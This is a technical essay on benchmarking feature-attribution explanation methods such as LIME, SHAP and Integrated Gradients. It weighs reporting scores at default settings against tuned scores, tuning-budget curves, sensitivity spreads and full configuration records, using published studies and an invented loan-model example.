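The phrase "default settings" can also cover values that no package uses. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on tabular data and wrote that they used default settings for all of them, "following the authors' guidelines". The table compares some of their values for a dataset with 20 features with the packages' defaults or the inventors' recommendations.

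| Setting | OpenXAI | Package or inventors |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, kernel width | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| LIME, samples | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| LIME, features cut into quartiles | no | yes |
| KernelSHAP, subsets | 500 | 25 in Captum, 2,088 in SHAP |
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 500 | about 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ | left out | included |

The kernel width looks like LIME's rule with the square root left out by mistake. Some of the other changes are probably improvements. More noisy copies bring SmoothGrad closer to its limit, and 500 subsets are much better than Captum's 25.

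The last row changes what the method computes, and it determines where Integrated Gradients comes in one of the rankings. Part of the benchmark uses logistic regression models, which compute

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and treats the coefficients $w$ as the correct explanation. The gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ times a positive number that is the same for all features. Averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline doesn't alter this, so without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, Integrated Gradients always ranks the features exactly as the coefficients do.

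With the factor and a baseline of zeros, the attribution becomes $w_i x_i$ times a positive number. This gives the same ranking as multiplying the gradient by the input, another of the six methods. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity loans, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the coefficients, while gradient times input had 0.291. If Agarwal and colleagues had used the inventors' formula with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients would also have scored 0.291 and tied for last with gradient times input and SHAP, instead of tying for first.

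Neither version of the method is wrong, because they answer different questions. The coefficients describe how the output responds to a change in each feature, and the products describe how much each feature contributes compared with zero. LIME's settings also suited the first question. Without quartiles, and with samples drawn close to the row, LIME estimates slopes, and it reached a correlation of 0.946. KernelSHAP measures contributions relative to the background data, so it was bound to do badly on this test even with perfect Shapley values.

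In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoided this problem by converting each method's output into contributions before comparing it with the true contributions. They explained models that are sums of simpler functions, so they knew what each part contributed to a prediction. They used defaults "in general" and did no tuning, but they made several exceptions. They let LIME include all features in an explanation instead of ten, and didn't divide the features into quartiles. For SHAP, they used a clustering algorithm to summarize the data in 100 background rows, and kept all features in the regression.

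They made these exceptions because they wanted accurate explanations rather than short ones. That seems fair, since their reduced images of handwritten digits have 120 pixels, and SHAP's current default would set at least 110 of the attributions to zero. But SHAP, which ranked first on every real dataset, wasn't run at its defaults. On the digits, its average error was 0.049, against 0.253 for LIME. These results show how accurate SHAP can be when it keeps every feature, but a user who runs KernelSHAP at its defaults may get much worse explanations.

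Turning off LIME's default quartile option may have made it fail more often. LIME produced explanations for only 39 per cent of the 2,000 synthetic models. It typically failed because it gave a model values for which the formula was undefined, such as a negative number where the formula takes a logarithm. With the option off, LIME draws values from a normal distribution, and some of them fall outside the range of the training data. The default draws values within the quartiles instead.

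### Protection against selective reporting

Carmichael and Scheirer also warn that users can adjust the settings until the explanations "look right", which is an argument for defaults. A benchmark's author could similarly try ten configurations of a favoured method and publish the best one. This isn't possible if everybody has to use values that somebody else chose.

But defaults offer this protection only if the tester fixes the package and version before seeing results. KernelSHAP's defaults differ between packages and between versions of SHAP, so a tester could try several, publish the most favourable result and truthfully say that it used the defaults. The same applies to the choice of background data and to exceptions like those above, even if each is reasonable on its own.

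Publishing the exact values lets readers see what "default" meant. Agarwal and colleagues list theirs in an appendix and a configuration file, which makes it easy to find where they differ from the packages' own defaults. But such a list doesn't prove that the tester chose the values in advance. A dated plan naming the package, version, function and any exceptions would be better evidence of that.

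Readers also need to check which part of an experiment used default settings. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) kept the defaults of the tree-based and linear models in their library to make the results easier to reproduce. These are the models being explained, not the explanation methods, most of which they ran through Captum. For the evaluation metrics, they replaced removed features with zeros, which is the most common choice but not a neutral one. Their datasets have up to 359 features, and with that many, KernelSHAP's score would depend heavily on whether the tester had raised Captum's default of 25 subsets.

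## What are the arguments against reporting only at defaults?

A benchmark that runs every method at its defaults measures what users will get if they change nothing. Most objections to reporting only that score concern the other conclusions readers draw from it, such as that one algorithm is better than another. How serious these objections are depends on whether the reader wants to choose a package, compare algorithms or understand why a bank refused them a loan.

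### One method, several defaults

Default settings can differ between software packages, so the same method can score differently depending on the package. If three packages implement LIME and five implement KernelSHAP, a tester can compare the two methods at defaults in 15 ways, and the same method may not win every comparison.

Researchers don't agree on what the defaults are. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of whether explanations of a model reveal how the underlying data behave, gives LIME's defaults as 1,000 samples and a kernel width of about 2.37. The LIME package's rule gives that width for ten features, but the package draws 5,000 samples by default for tabular data, not 1,000.

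The obvious remedy is to treat a specific version of the package as the thing being tested. *Thermostat* (2021), a collection of ready-made explanations for language-processing models, already works this way. Each version of a dataset has a configuration file that records the settings, and the maintainers can publish a new version if someone finds a bug or a better practice.

Results at defaults are useful to someone deciding which package to install, but they don't help a researcher who wants to know which algorithm is better, because a result for one package may not hold for another. They also go out of date when the defaults change, as SHAP's did in 2025.

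### Unequal computation

Default settings also give methods very different amounts of computation. The table shows how many times each package runs the model to explain one prediction on a dataset with 20 features. It assumes 100 background rows for SHAP and a single baseline for Captum.

| Method at defaults | Calculation | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP in Captum | 25 subsets | 25 |
| LIME in Captum | 50 samples | 50 |
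| LIME in its own package | 5,000 samples | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP in SHAP | 2,088 subsets × 100 rows | 208,800 |

If each run takes a millisecond, KernelSHAP needs about three and a half minutes in SHAP and a fortieth of a second in Captum.

Such differences can decide a ranking. Suppose that two methods have no error except sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

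| | Default runs | Error at default | Error at 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Method B | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Method B has a much lower error than method A at defaults, but with equal computation its error is twice method A's. Method A would need only 2,500 runs to match method B's default result.

Much of the gap between two methods can come from their sample counts, as Müller and colleagues' measurements with Captum show. On Breast Cancer, repeated KernelSHAP explanations were more than two million times as far apart as repeated LIME explanations at default settings. When both methods used 50 samples, the KernelSHAP explanations were about 13 times as far apart as the LIME ones. LIME was still steadier, although these distances also depend on the size of each method's attributions.

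A benchmark that reports only the error at default settings hides differences in speed. Users who leave method A at 100 runs get their explanation a hundred times faster than users of method B. Defenders of defaults can correctly reply that these users will still get an error of 0.10, whatever the method could achieve with more runs.

Unequal computation doesn't explain every ranking, however. Nourelahi and colleagues published the number of forward passes (running the network once) and backward passes (computing a gradient) that each method uses at its default settings. They also published each method's localisation score, the percentage of pictures in which a box drawn around the highlighted region matched the annotated box well enough, but the scores for the last four methods come from tuned settings.

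| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time per picture | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.03 s | 47% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.03 s | 62% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 50 | 0.2 s | 45% |
| SHAP, gradient version | 200 | 200 | 1.1 s | 43% |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0 | 7.2 s | 45% |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 500 | 500 | 7.5 s | 32% |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0 | 8.5 s | 57% |
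| Extremal Perturbation | 3,200 | 3,200 | 32 s | 59% |

Grad-CAM had the best score with one forward and one backward pass, while Extremal Perturbation took more than 900 times as long and scored slightly lower. The number of passes also predicts running time poorly. RISE ran the network eight times as often as LIME but took only 17 per cent longer.

More computation may not improve a method's score on a particular metric. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, quadrupling SHAP's background sample did not significantly change how well its explanations matched the data. The objection is therefore most serious for sampling methods whose default number of samples is too low, such as KernelSHAP in Captum.

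### Defaults made for other models

Developers choose defaults using the models and data they have, and those values may not suit other models. For example, most of the robust image classifiers that Nourelahi and colleagues tested needed different settings from the standard ones.

The best value can vary between networks that differ only in their initial weights. For SmoothGrad on Dry Bean, Müller and colleagues counted 39 of 99 networks as converged with 50 noisy copies, 87 with 100 and all 99 with 125. They suggest, among other things, shipping software without default values so that users have to choose.

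One could reply that a method should score lower if it needs retuning for every new model. This seems fair, because many users would never notice that a default had stopped working. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied explanation methods and found that most models presented as explainable came without any evaluation of the method used.

A score at defaults doesn't measure how hard it is to fix poor default settings. On robust networks, Meaningful Perturbation worked best with 10 steps instead of 500, so the user only has to change one number, and the explanation then takes about a fiftieth of the computation. Retuning RISE with the full grid search would take about 30 hours per network. If both methods lost the same amount of accuracy at their defaults, a benchmark that used those defaults would penalise them equally.

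The time retuning adds to each explanation also depends on how many explanations the user needs. Thirty hours of tuning adds about one second to the 8.5 seconds RISE already takes per picture if the user has 100,000 pictures to explain, but three hours per picture if the user has ten.

A low score at defaults is a fair warning to people whose models resemble those in the benchmark, but it may not apply to other models.

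### Methods that tune themselves

Some methods choose their own settings for each model or prediction. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width, and Morasso and colleagues propose a search for a baseline on the model's decision boundary. A rule against tuning still allows these searches, so the benchmark compares tuned methods with methods whose settings are fixed.

A built-in search is an advantage for someone choosing software, because they get its benefits without having to understand it. However, it takes extra computing time. The developers of a fixed method could add a search too if the benefits justified that extra time.

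Reporting only at defaults is especially a problem for a researcher who wants to know why one method won. The R package for KernelSHAP, for instance, keeps sampling until the standard errors are small enough. If it beats LIME run with a fixed number of samples, the reason may be the Shapley values or just the stopping rule. Giving LIME the same stopping rule would help separate the two.

The advantage becomes unfair when a method tunes itself on the same quantity that the benchmark measures. OptiLIME, for example, adjusts the kernel width to reach whatever local fit the user asks for. If a benchmark scored local fit, OptiLIME's score would mostly reflect the fit the user requested. A better result would be evidence for the search if the test measured something the search doesn't optimise, such as whether the method finds a feature the model is known to use.

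### Authors' incentives

Researchers who propose a new method usually choose its default settings, often while running the experiments for the paper. If they then compare it at defaults with older methods, whose defaults were chosen for other experiments, the comparison tends to favor the new method.

*A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) describes this bias in another field. Ideally, researchers would tune every algorithm they compare, but the paper acknowledges that this may take too much computation. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) points out that authors may introduce the bias unintentionally, by giving competing methods poor settings or choosing a variant that experts know to be weak.

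Papers on explaining graph neural networks differ in how they choose settings. These networks take graphs as input, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, and an explanation typically picks out the connections that matter. *GANExplainer* (2023) runs competing methods with the settings reported in their own papers. This may be fair, since the paper also copies the experimental conditions of one competitor, Gem, so Gem's published settings should suit the test.

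*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the recommended settings of competing methods unless it reports otherwise, but it lists dataset-specific settings for three of them. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses settings that other researchers had fine-tuned for two explanation methods, and those of the original implementation for a third. This difference doesn't obviously favour the paper's own proposal, which is about how to train the networks, but it could mislead a reader who used the results to rank the three explanation methods.

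Tuning the competing methods is sometimes feasible. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ran a grid search over three learning rates and three values of weight decay for those that had settings to tune. For one method, it also tried 10, 100 and 1,000 altered copies of the graph.

These four papers show that "we compared our method with the state of the art" can mean anything from copying published numbers to searching over settings for each competitor. None of them proves that its authors gave their own method an advantage.

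The problem is worse for LIME because, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), papers that propose a variant often compare it only with the standard version. A new variant can then look like progress by beating standard LIME, perhaps at its defaults, even if an earlier variant had already fixed the same flaw.

It is hard to say how much of a new method's apparent advantage comes from badly chosen settings for its competitors. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) paired up four new methods from biostatistics and tested each one with the data, competitors and evaluation criteria from the other method's paper. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers.

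The two papers in one pair ran the same competitor with different settings. One used 10 iterations and at most 5 clusters, the other 30 and at most 15. Even so, Nießl and colleagues attribute the drop in performance mainly to the different datasets. The same may be true of explanation methods, though four methods from another field are not much evidence for it. If so, giving every competitor good settings would remove only part of the bias.

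Developers could also choose defaults that suit a well-known benchmark. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, even for linear models, which methods do best on deletion and insertion tests depends on what the test puts in place of removed pixels. A developer who knew that a popular benchmark used zeros could therefore make zeros the default baseline. This would be hard to detect, because zeros are also the simplest choice, and Haug and colleagues often found them in practice.

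An independent benchmark run at defaults gives some protection, because developers can't retune their methods once the tester has fixed the versions. It gives less if they knew the tests in advance. Compare-xAI took all its tests from earlier papers, so the developers of later methods could have looked them up. The argument about incentives is therefore strongest against comparisons by a method's own developers and weakest against independent tests on new data.

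### Explanations for people affected by a decision

A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan may want an explanation that the applicant can't use against it, rather than a good one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such situations adversarial. They argue that the bank doesn't need to falsify anything, because it has many reasonable options for the explanation method, its settings, the model, and the reference data with which the method compares the applicant.

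Bordt and colleagues show how the choice of explanation method affects the result, using a model that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, SHAP gave a large attribution to age. DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the decision, gave the largest attribution to capital gains. They took this example from the first six people in the test data, so they didn't have to search through many cases to find it.

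The bank has further choices if it explains a decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. For example, it might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with an income 10,000 euros higher. On German Credit, a dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of this kind for each person. The bank could pick one that mentions the applicant's savings and leave out one that mentions something more embarrassing.

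A made-up dataset with two groups of people shows the effect of the reference data. For the same person and the same model, SHAP gave nearly all of the attribution to one feature when it compared the person only with their own group, and nearly all of it to the other feature when it compared the person with the whole dataset.

Even if the bank insists on accurate predictions, it can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where they agreed. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the changes that would reverse a decision by a model made of decision trees would also reverse the same decision by a logistic regression.

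An applicant may see nothing odd in an explanation even when something is wrong with the model. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

### Would prescribed settings help?

A regulator could require every bank to use the same method at the same settings. This would at least stop a bank from trying several configurations and sending the applicant the most convenient result. Suppose a feature the bank would rather not mention comes first in half of all reasonable configurations. If the bank can choose among five configurations with independent results, it can avoid naming that feature first in 31 cases out of 32. With one prescribed configuration, it can do so only half the time. Real configurations tend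 to agree more than independent ones would, so the benefit would be smaller.

A regulator that prescribed defaults would also have to prescribe the method. Bordt and colleagues used the settings recommended in each package's documentation where these existed, so their example with age and capital gains shows what can happen when everyone follows the recommendations. The regulator would also have to specify the reference data, for which SHAP's KernelSHAP has no default. It could require "all applicants approved in the past year", which is precise enough to check, rather than "a representative sample", which would leave the bank much of its freedom.

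Even then, the bank could decide which reason the applicant reads by choosing the model. Suppose every applicant's monthly salary equals the amount paid into their account. A model whose score is half the salary and one whose score is half the deposits then give every applicant the same score. If an applicant has 4,000 euros of each and the approved applicants average 6,000, SHAP with the same prescribed settings, including approved applicants as background data, gives −1,000 to salary for the first model and −1,000 to deposits for the second.

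According to a 2022 review by Bordt and colleagues, the General Data Protection Regulation and the draft AI Act both left open how to meet their transparency requirements technically, so neither fixed an explanation method or its settings. The regulation requires organisations that make certain fully automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Guidance on it asked for simple ways to convey the reasons or criteria, not necessarily the full algorithm. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The Act became law in 2024, after the review, so the review doesn't show whether any regulator or standards body has since specified such settings.

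Bordt and colleagues would rather have an outside examiner test the model directly. An examiner who can submit invented applicants can compare approval rates between groups, or change one feature and see whether the decision changes. They conclude that explanations are useless to anyone with this kind of access.

That seems right for an examiner looking for discrimination, but a refused applicant usually has no such access and may only want to know what to change before applying again. For this purpose, a statement such as "you would have been approved with debts below 5,000 euros" has an advantage over a list of attributions because an examiner can check it with a single run of the model, whatever settings the bank used to find it.

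## What can be reported besides a score at defaults?

Besides an explanation method's score at its defaults, a tester can publish the score after tuning, the score for each amount of tuning, the spread of scores over reasonable settings, and a full record of the configuration. Researchers who compare predictive models and training algorithms already report most of these, and some need hardly any extra computation.

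### Default and tuned scores

The simplest addition is a second column for scores after tuning. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models for tabular data on 51 datasets. They trained nearly every model at its defaults and at 200 other randomly drawn configurations. They reported the default result, a "tuned" result from the configuration that did best, and a third result that combines the predictions of several configurations.

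The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons out of eleven, and a random forest at its defaults is rated 1,000. The table shows two models made of decision trees (CatBoost and LightGBM) and two neural networks, along with each model's training time per 1,000 rows.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and combined | Time at default | Time with tuning |
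|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 | 7 s | 1,658 s |
| TabM | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 | 10 s | 3,286 s |
| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 | 22 s | 6,565 s |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 | 2 s | 417 s |

CatBoost's lead over LightGBM means that it should win 79 per cent of their comparisons at defaults, but only 54 per cent after tuning. Readers need both results to see that LightGBM comes close to CatBoost only when tuned. Many users could reasonably keep CatBoost's defaults, because tuning takes about 240 times as long and raises its rating so little that the 95 per cent intervals overlap.

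The scores in the tuned column depend on which values the search may try. Erickson and colleagues agreed on these values with the models' developers where they could. They left two models untuned because their developers had specified nothing to tune. For each split of a dataset, they used one part to choose the configuration and the other to calculate the published score.

A benchmark of explanation methods could copy the first two columns. The default score needs no extra runs if the search includes the default. A method without numerical settings, such as Grad-CAM, gets the same score in both columns. The third column would be harder to copy, because averaging LIME's attributions from a narrow and a wide kernel would mix answers to two different questions.

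The main drawback is how much computation the search takes. All the experiments for TabArena took about 15 years of computing time. Someone testing explanation methods doesn't have to retrain the models, but does have to produce and score new explanations for every configuration.

### Scores for different tuning budgets

A tuned score also depends on how many configurations the tester tried. A user who plans to try five configurations learns little from the best score out of 200. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a curve that gives the expected best score for each number of trials. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived much the same quantity.

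Suppose a researcher has scored $N$ random configurations and sorted the scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(N)}$. The estimate for the best of $n$ random configurations is

$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The term $(i/N)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ draws fall among the $i$ lowest scores, so the bracket is the probability that the best draw is exactly $v_{(i)}$.

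Take two invented methods with three scores each: 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 for method A, and 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75 for method B. With two trials, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the estimate for B is

$$\frac{0.40 + 3 \times 0.55 + 5 \times 0.75}{9} = 0.644$$

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 0.685 |

Method A is better for someone who will try one random configuration, and method B for someone who will try two or more. The first row shows the score for a random configuration, not for the defaults, which somebody chose and which may be much better. A tester can add the default as a separate point at zero trials.

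Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they compared logistic regression with a neural network for classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more. A trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a graphics card, so the same number of trials took much longer for the network. Researchers can also plot the curve against time.

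The curve can also reveal unreported tuning. For a well-known model that answers questions about a text, Dodge and colleagues estimated that a random search would need 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics card, to match the published score. The original paper didn't say how the settings were chosen.

Even without a curve, a reader can draw some conclusions from unequal tuning budgets. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with little tuning beats one with a lot, more tuning of the winner wouldn't change the result. But if the heavily tuned method wins, the reason may be the method or the tuning.

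The curve can be drawn from the results of a random search without further runs. Its formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't work with the Bayesian searches in OptiLIME and AutoXAI, where each trial depends on the earlier ones. It does work with a complete grid, so Nourelahi and colleagues could have drawn a curve from the 105 combinations they tried for RISE.

However, the formula allows the same configuration to come up twice, and Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimates too low on average. They recommend averaging the best score over all sets of $n$ different configurations. For two trials, this gives 0.633 for A and 0.683 for B, so B still leads. In one of their simulations, though, the low estimates put the wrong text classifier first. They also found that, at 20 trials, 95 per cent intervals calculated with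 the usual resampling method contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) offers confidence bands that keep their stated coverage even with few trials.

A tester must also choose configurations on inputs that don't count towards the final score, or luck can inflate the estimates (*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, 2013). Suppose that on new inputs B's best configuration gets 0.70 instead of 0.75, and every other score in the example stays the same. With the same weights, B's estimate for two trials is 0.617, below A's 0.629. B now needs three trials to take the lead (0.650 to 0.633).

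### Spread over reasonable settings

Some users won't tune the method but still want to know how much its settings matter. A tester can tell them by running the method at several reasonable configurations and reporting the spread of scores.

Dembinsky and colleagues include sensitivity to settings among the metrics in their review. DFKI, the German research institute where they work, describes two versions of this metric in its online catalogue. One compares the explanations of the same input at different settings, and the other compares their scores for fidelity or a similar quality. Reporting both is best, since Bansal and colleagues found that average scores can stay the same while individual heatmaps change. The metric can also help with tuning, according to the catalogue, by changing a setting gradually and looking for a range where the explanations become stable.

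Low sensitivity isn't enough to make a method good. A method that ignored the model and always returned the same attributions would be perfectly insensitive. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, make the same point about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. An optimiser that does equally badly at every setting is easy to tune, because no setting is better than another. The tester should therefore report the scores along with their spread, and preferably the score of a random explanation too.

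High sensitivity to a setting isn't always a fault either, because some settings, such as the kernel width, change what the method estimates. It helps to report the spread in results from these settings separately from the spread from settings such as the sample count, which is all error.

The spread also depends on which settings the tester considers reasonable, and how many. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 2.3 standard deviations for five configurations and 3.7 for 20. The standard deviation is easier to compare between benchmarks, provided each tester lists the configurations.

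Measuring the spread takes one more set of explanations for each configuration. It doesn't require separate inputs for choosing and scoring, because the tester doesn't choose anything.

### A record of the configuration

Writing down the configuration takes almost no computation, but researchers often leave out important parts of it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing against a list of details they recommend reporting.

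| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Best settings (at least some) | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Computing equipment | 18% |
| Number of configurations tried | 10% |
| Range of values searched | 8% |

None of the papers reported everything on the list. Most showed which settings scored best but not how hard the researchers had searched for them.

The record for an explanation method should name the package, its version and the function, and give the value of every setting, including those the software computed. It should also identify the background data, the units of the model's output and the settings of the evaluation metric. A reader can tell from such a list that OpenXAI didn't use the LIME package's default kernel width.

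Random seeds belong in the record too, but using a single seed for all inputs can produce the same chance artifact in every explanation, as happened with RISE on the brain scans. Using a different seed for each input and reporting the full list avoids this and still lets others repeat the run.

Publishing the attributions themselves is also useful, because anyone who distrusts the tester's metric can then calculate another. Attributions for 1,000 rows with 16 features are only 16,000 numbers. Erickson and colleagues similarly save the predictions of every model they train, so that others can calculate new metrics or combine models without repeating the training.

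A reader can use a record of what the tester ran to repeat the test, but not to judge whether the explanations are any good.

### What optimiser benchmarks found

Researchers who compare optimisers have measured how much worse defaults perform than tuned settings. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested 15 optimisers on eight training problems. They ran each at its defaults and after 25, 50 and 75 tuning trials, which took 53,760 training runs. They tuned on validation data and reported results on test data.

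With 50 trials, the median improvement over the defaults was about 3.4 per cent, and further trials brought smaller gains. The improvement varied greatly between optimisers and problems. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, often did well at its defaults, while plain stochastic gradient descent needed tuning. Trying several optimisers at their defaults and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one. Schmidt and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other kinds of problem, such as training transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

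Sivaprasad and colleagues compared optimisers at different tuning budgets on nine tasks. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget. Versions of stochastic gradient descent were about 20 per cent worse with few trials and 10 per cent worse with many. Tuning all of Adam's settings was worse than tuning only the learning rate with few trials, but came within 2 or 3 per cent of it with many.

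They also propose that an optimiser's inventors publish a distribution from which to draw settings, and that benchmarks treat that distribution as part of the method. The maintainers of an explanation package could similarly publish a sensible range next to each default. *DeepOBS* (2019), the collection of test problems that both groups used, adds that every optimiser should get the same amount of computation for tuning.

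These results apply only partly to explanation methods, which lack the agreed measure of success that optimisers have. People may disagree about whether an optimiser's speed or final accuracy matters more, but everyone wants the trained network to make few errors on new data. A developer who tries five optimisers can therefore keep the network with the lowest error. When the developer tries five explanation methods, the choice depends on the metric, and the method with the highest score may not give the explanation the developer needs.

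The lesson from the optimiser studies does apply when an explanation method estimates a defined quantity. If a model has few enough features for a tester to calculate exact Shapley values for fixed background data, KernelSHAP's error is as clear a measure as a classifier's error rate. The tester can then compare default and tuned sample counts, as the optimiser studies compared default and tuned settings.

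### A sample report

Suppose a bank uses a model with 16 features to decide on loans, and a tester wants to evaluate LIME on the model's refusals. The question is which features would do most to reverse a refusal if their values matched those of approved applicants. The results below are invented.

To score an explanation, the tester takes the three features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs, and replaces their values with those of an approved applicant. The tester repeats this with 20 approved applicants. The score is the share of these altered applications that the model approves, so higher is better.

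The tester tries LIME's default configuration and four random ones, which vary the kernel width and whether LIME divides features into quartiles. The tester uses the first 1,000 refused applicants to choose a configuration and another 1,000 to score it.

| Configuration | Kernel width | Quartiles | Score for choosing | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.0 | yes | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 5.2 | yes | 0.42 | 0.43 |
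| 2 | 1.6 | yes | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.1 | no | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.8 | no | 0.56 | 0.54 |

From these scores and a few extra runs, the tester can publish the following report:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Score at defaults | 0.43 |
| Score after tuning | 0.54, with configuration 4 |
| Score of three random features | 0.20 |
| Scores when average values of approved applicants replace the features | 0.40 at defaults, 0.49 after tuning |
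| Expected score after the default and 1, 2, 3 or 4 random trials | 0.48, 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Standard deviation over the five configurations | 0.05 |
| Same top feature at defaults and after tuning | 58% of applicants |
| Same top feature at defaults with a new seed | 94% of applicants |
| Software | LIME package 0.2.0.1, tabular explainer |
| Other settings | 5,000 samples, Euclidean distance, ridge penalty of 1, 10 features per explanation |
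| Files | model, applicant numbers, seeds, attributions, code |

To calculate the expected score after one trial, the tester considers each random configuration in turn. Configuration 1 did worse than the default on the first group, so the tester would keep the default and get 0.43. The other three would replace the default and give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.54. The expected score is the average of these four results, 0.48.

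Users who keep LIME's default get explanations that do much better than picking features at random. They can do better still by changing one setting, turning off quartiles, since both configurations without quartiles beat all those with them. The gain persists with a different replacement for the features, so it probably isn't peculiar to the first test. But tuning changes the top feature for 42 per cent of applicants, partly because LIME estimates slopes when it doesn't use quartiles. A bank that sends these explanations to applicants should know this before it switches.

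A score at defaults alone would take 5 million predictions from the model, 5,000 for each of 1,000 applicants. The full report would take about 25 million if the tester reuses the model's outputs for different kernel widths. At 100,000 predictions a second, the score would take 50 seconds and the full report about four minutes. At a tenth of a second per prediction, they would take six days and 29 days. With a model that slow, the tester could use 100 applicants in each group and finish the full report in about three days, with roughly three times as much sampling error in the scores.
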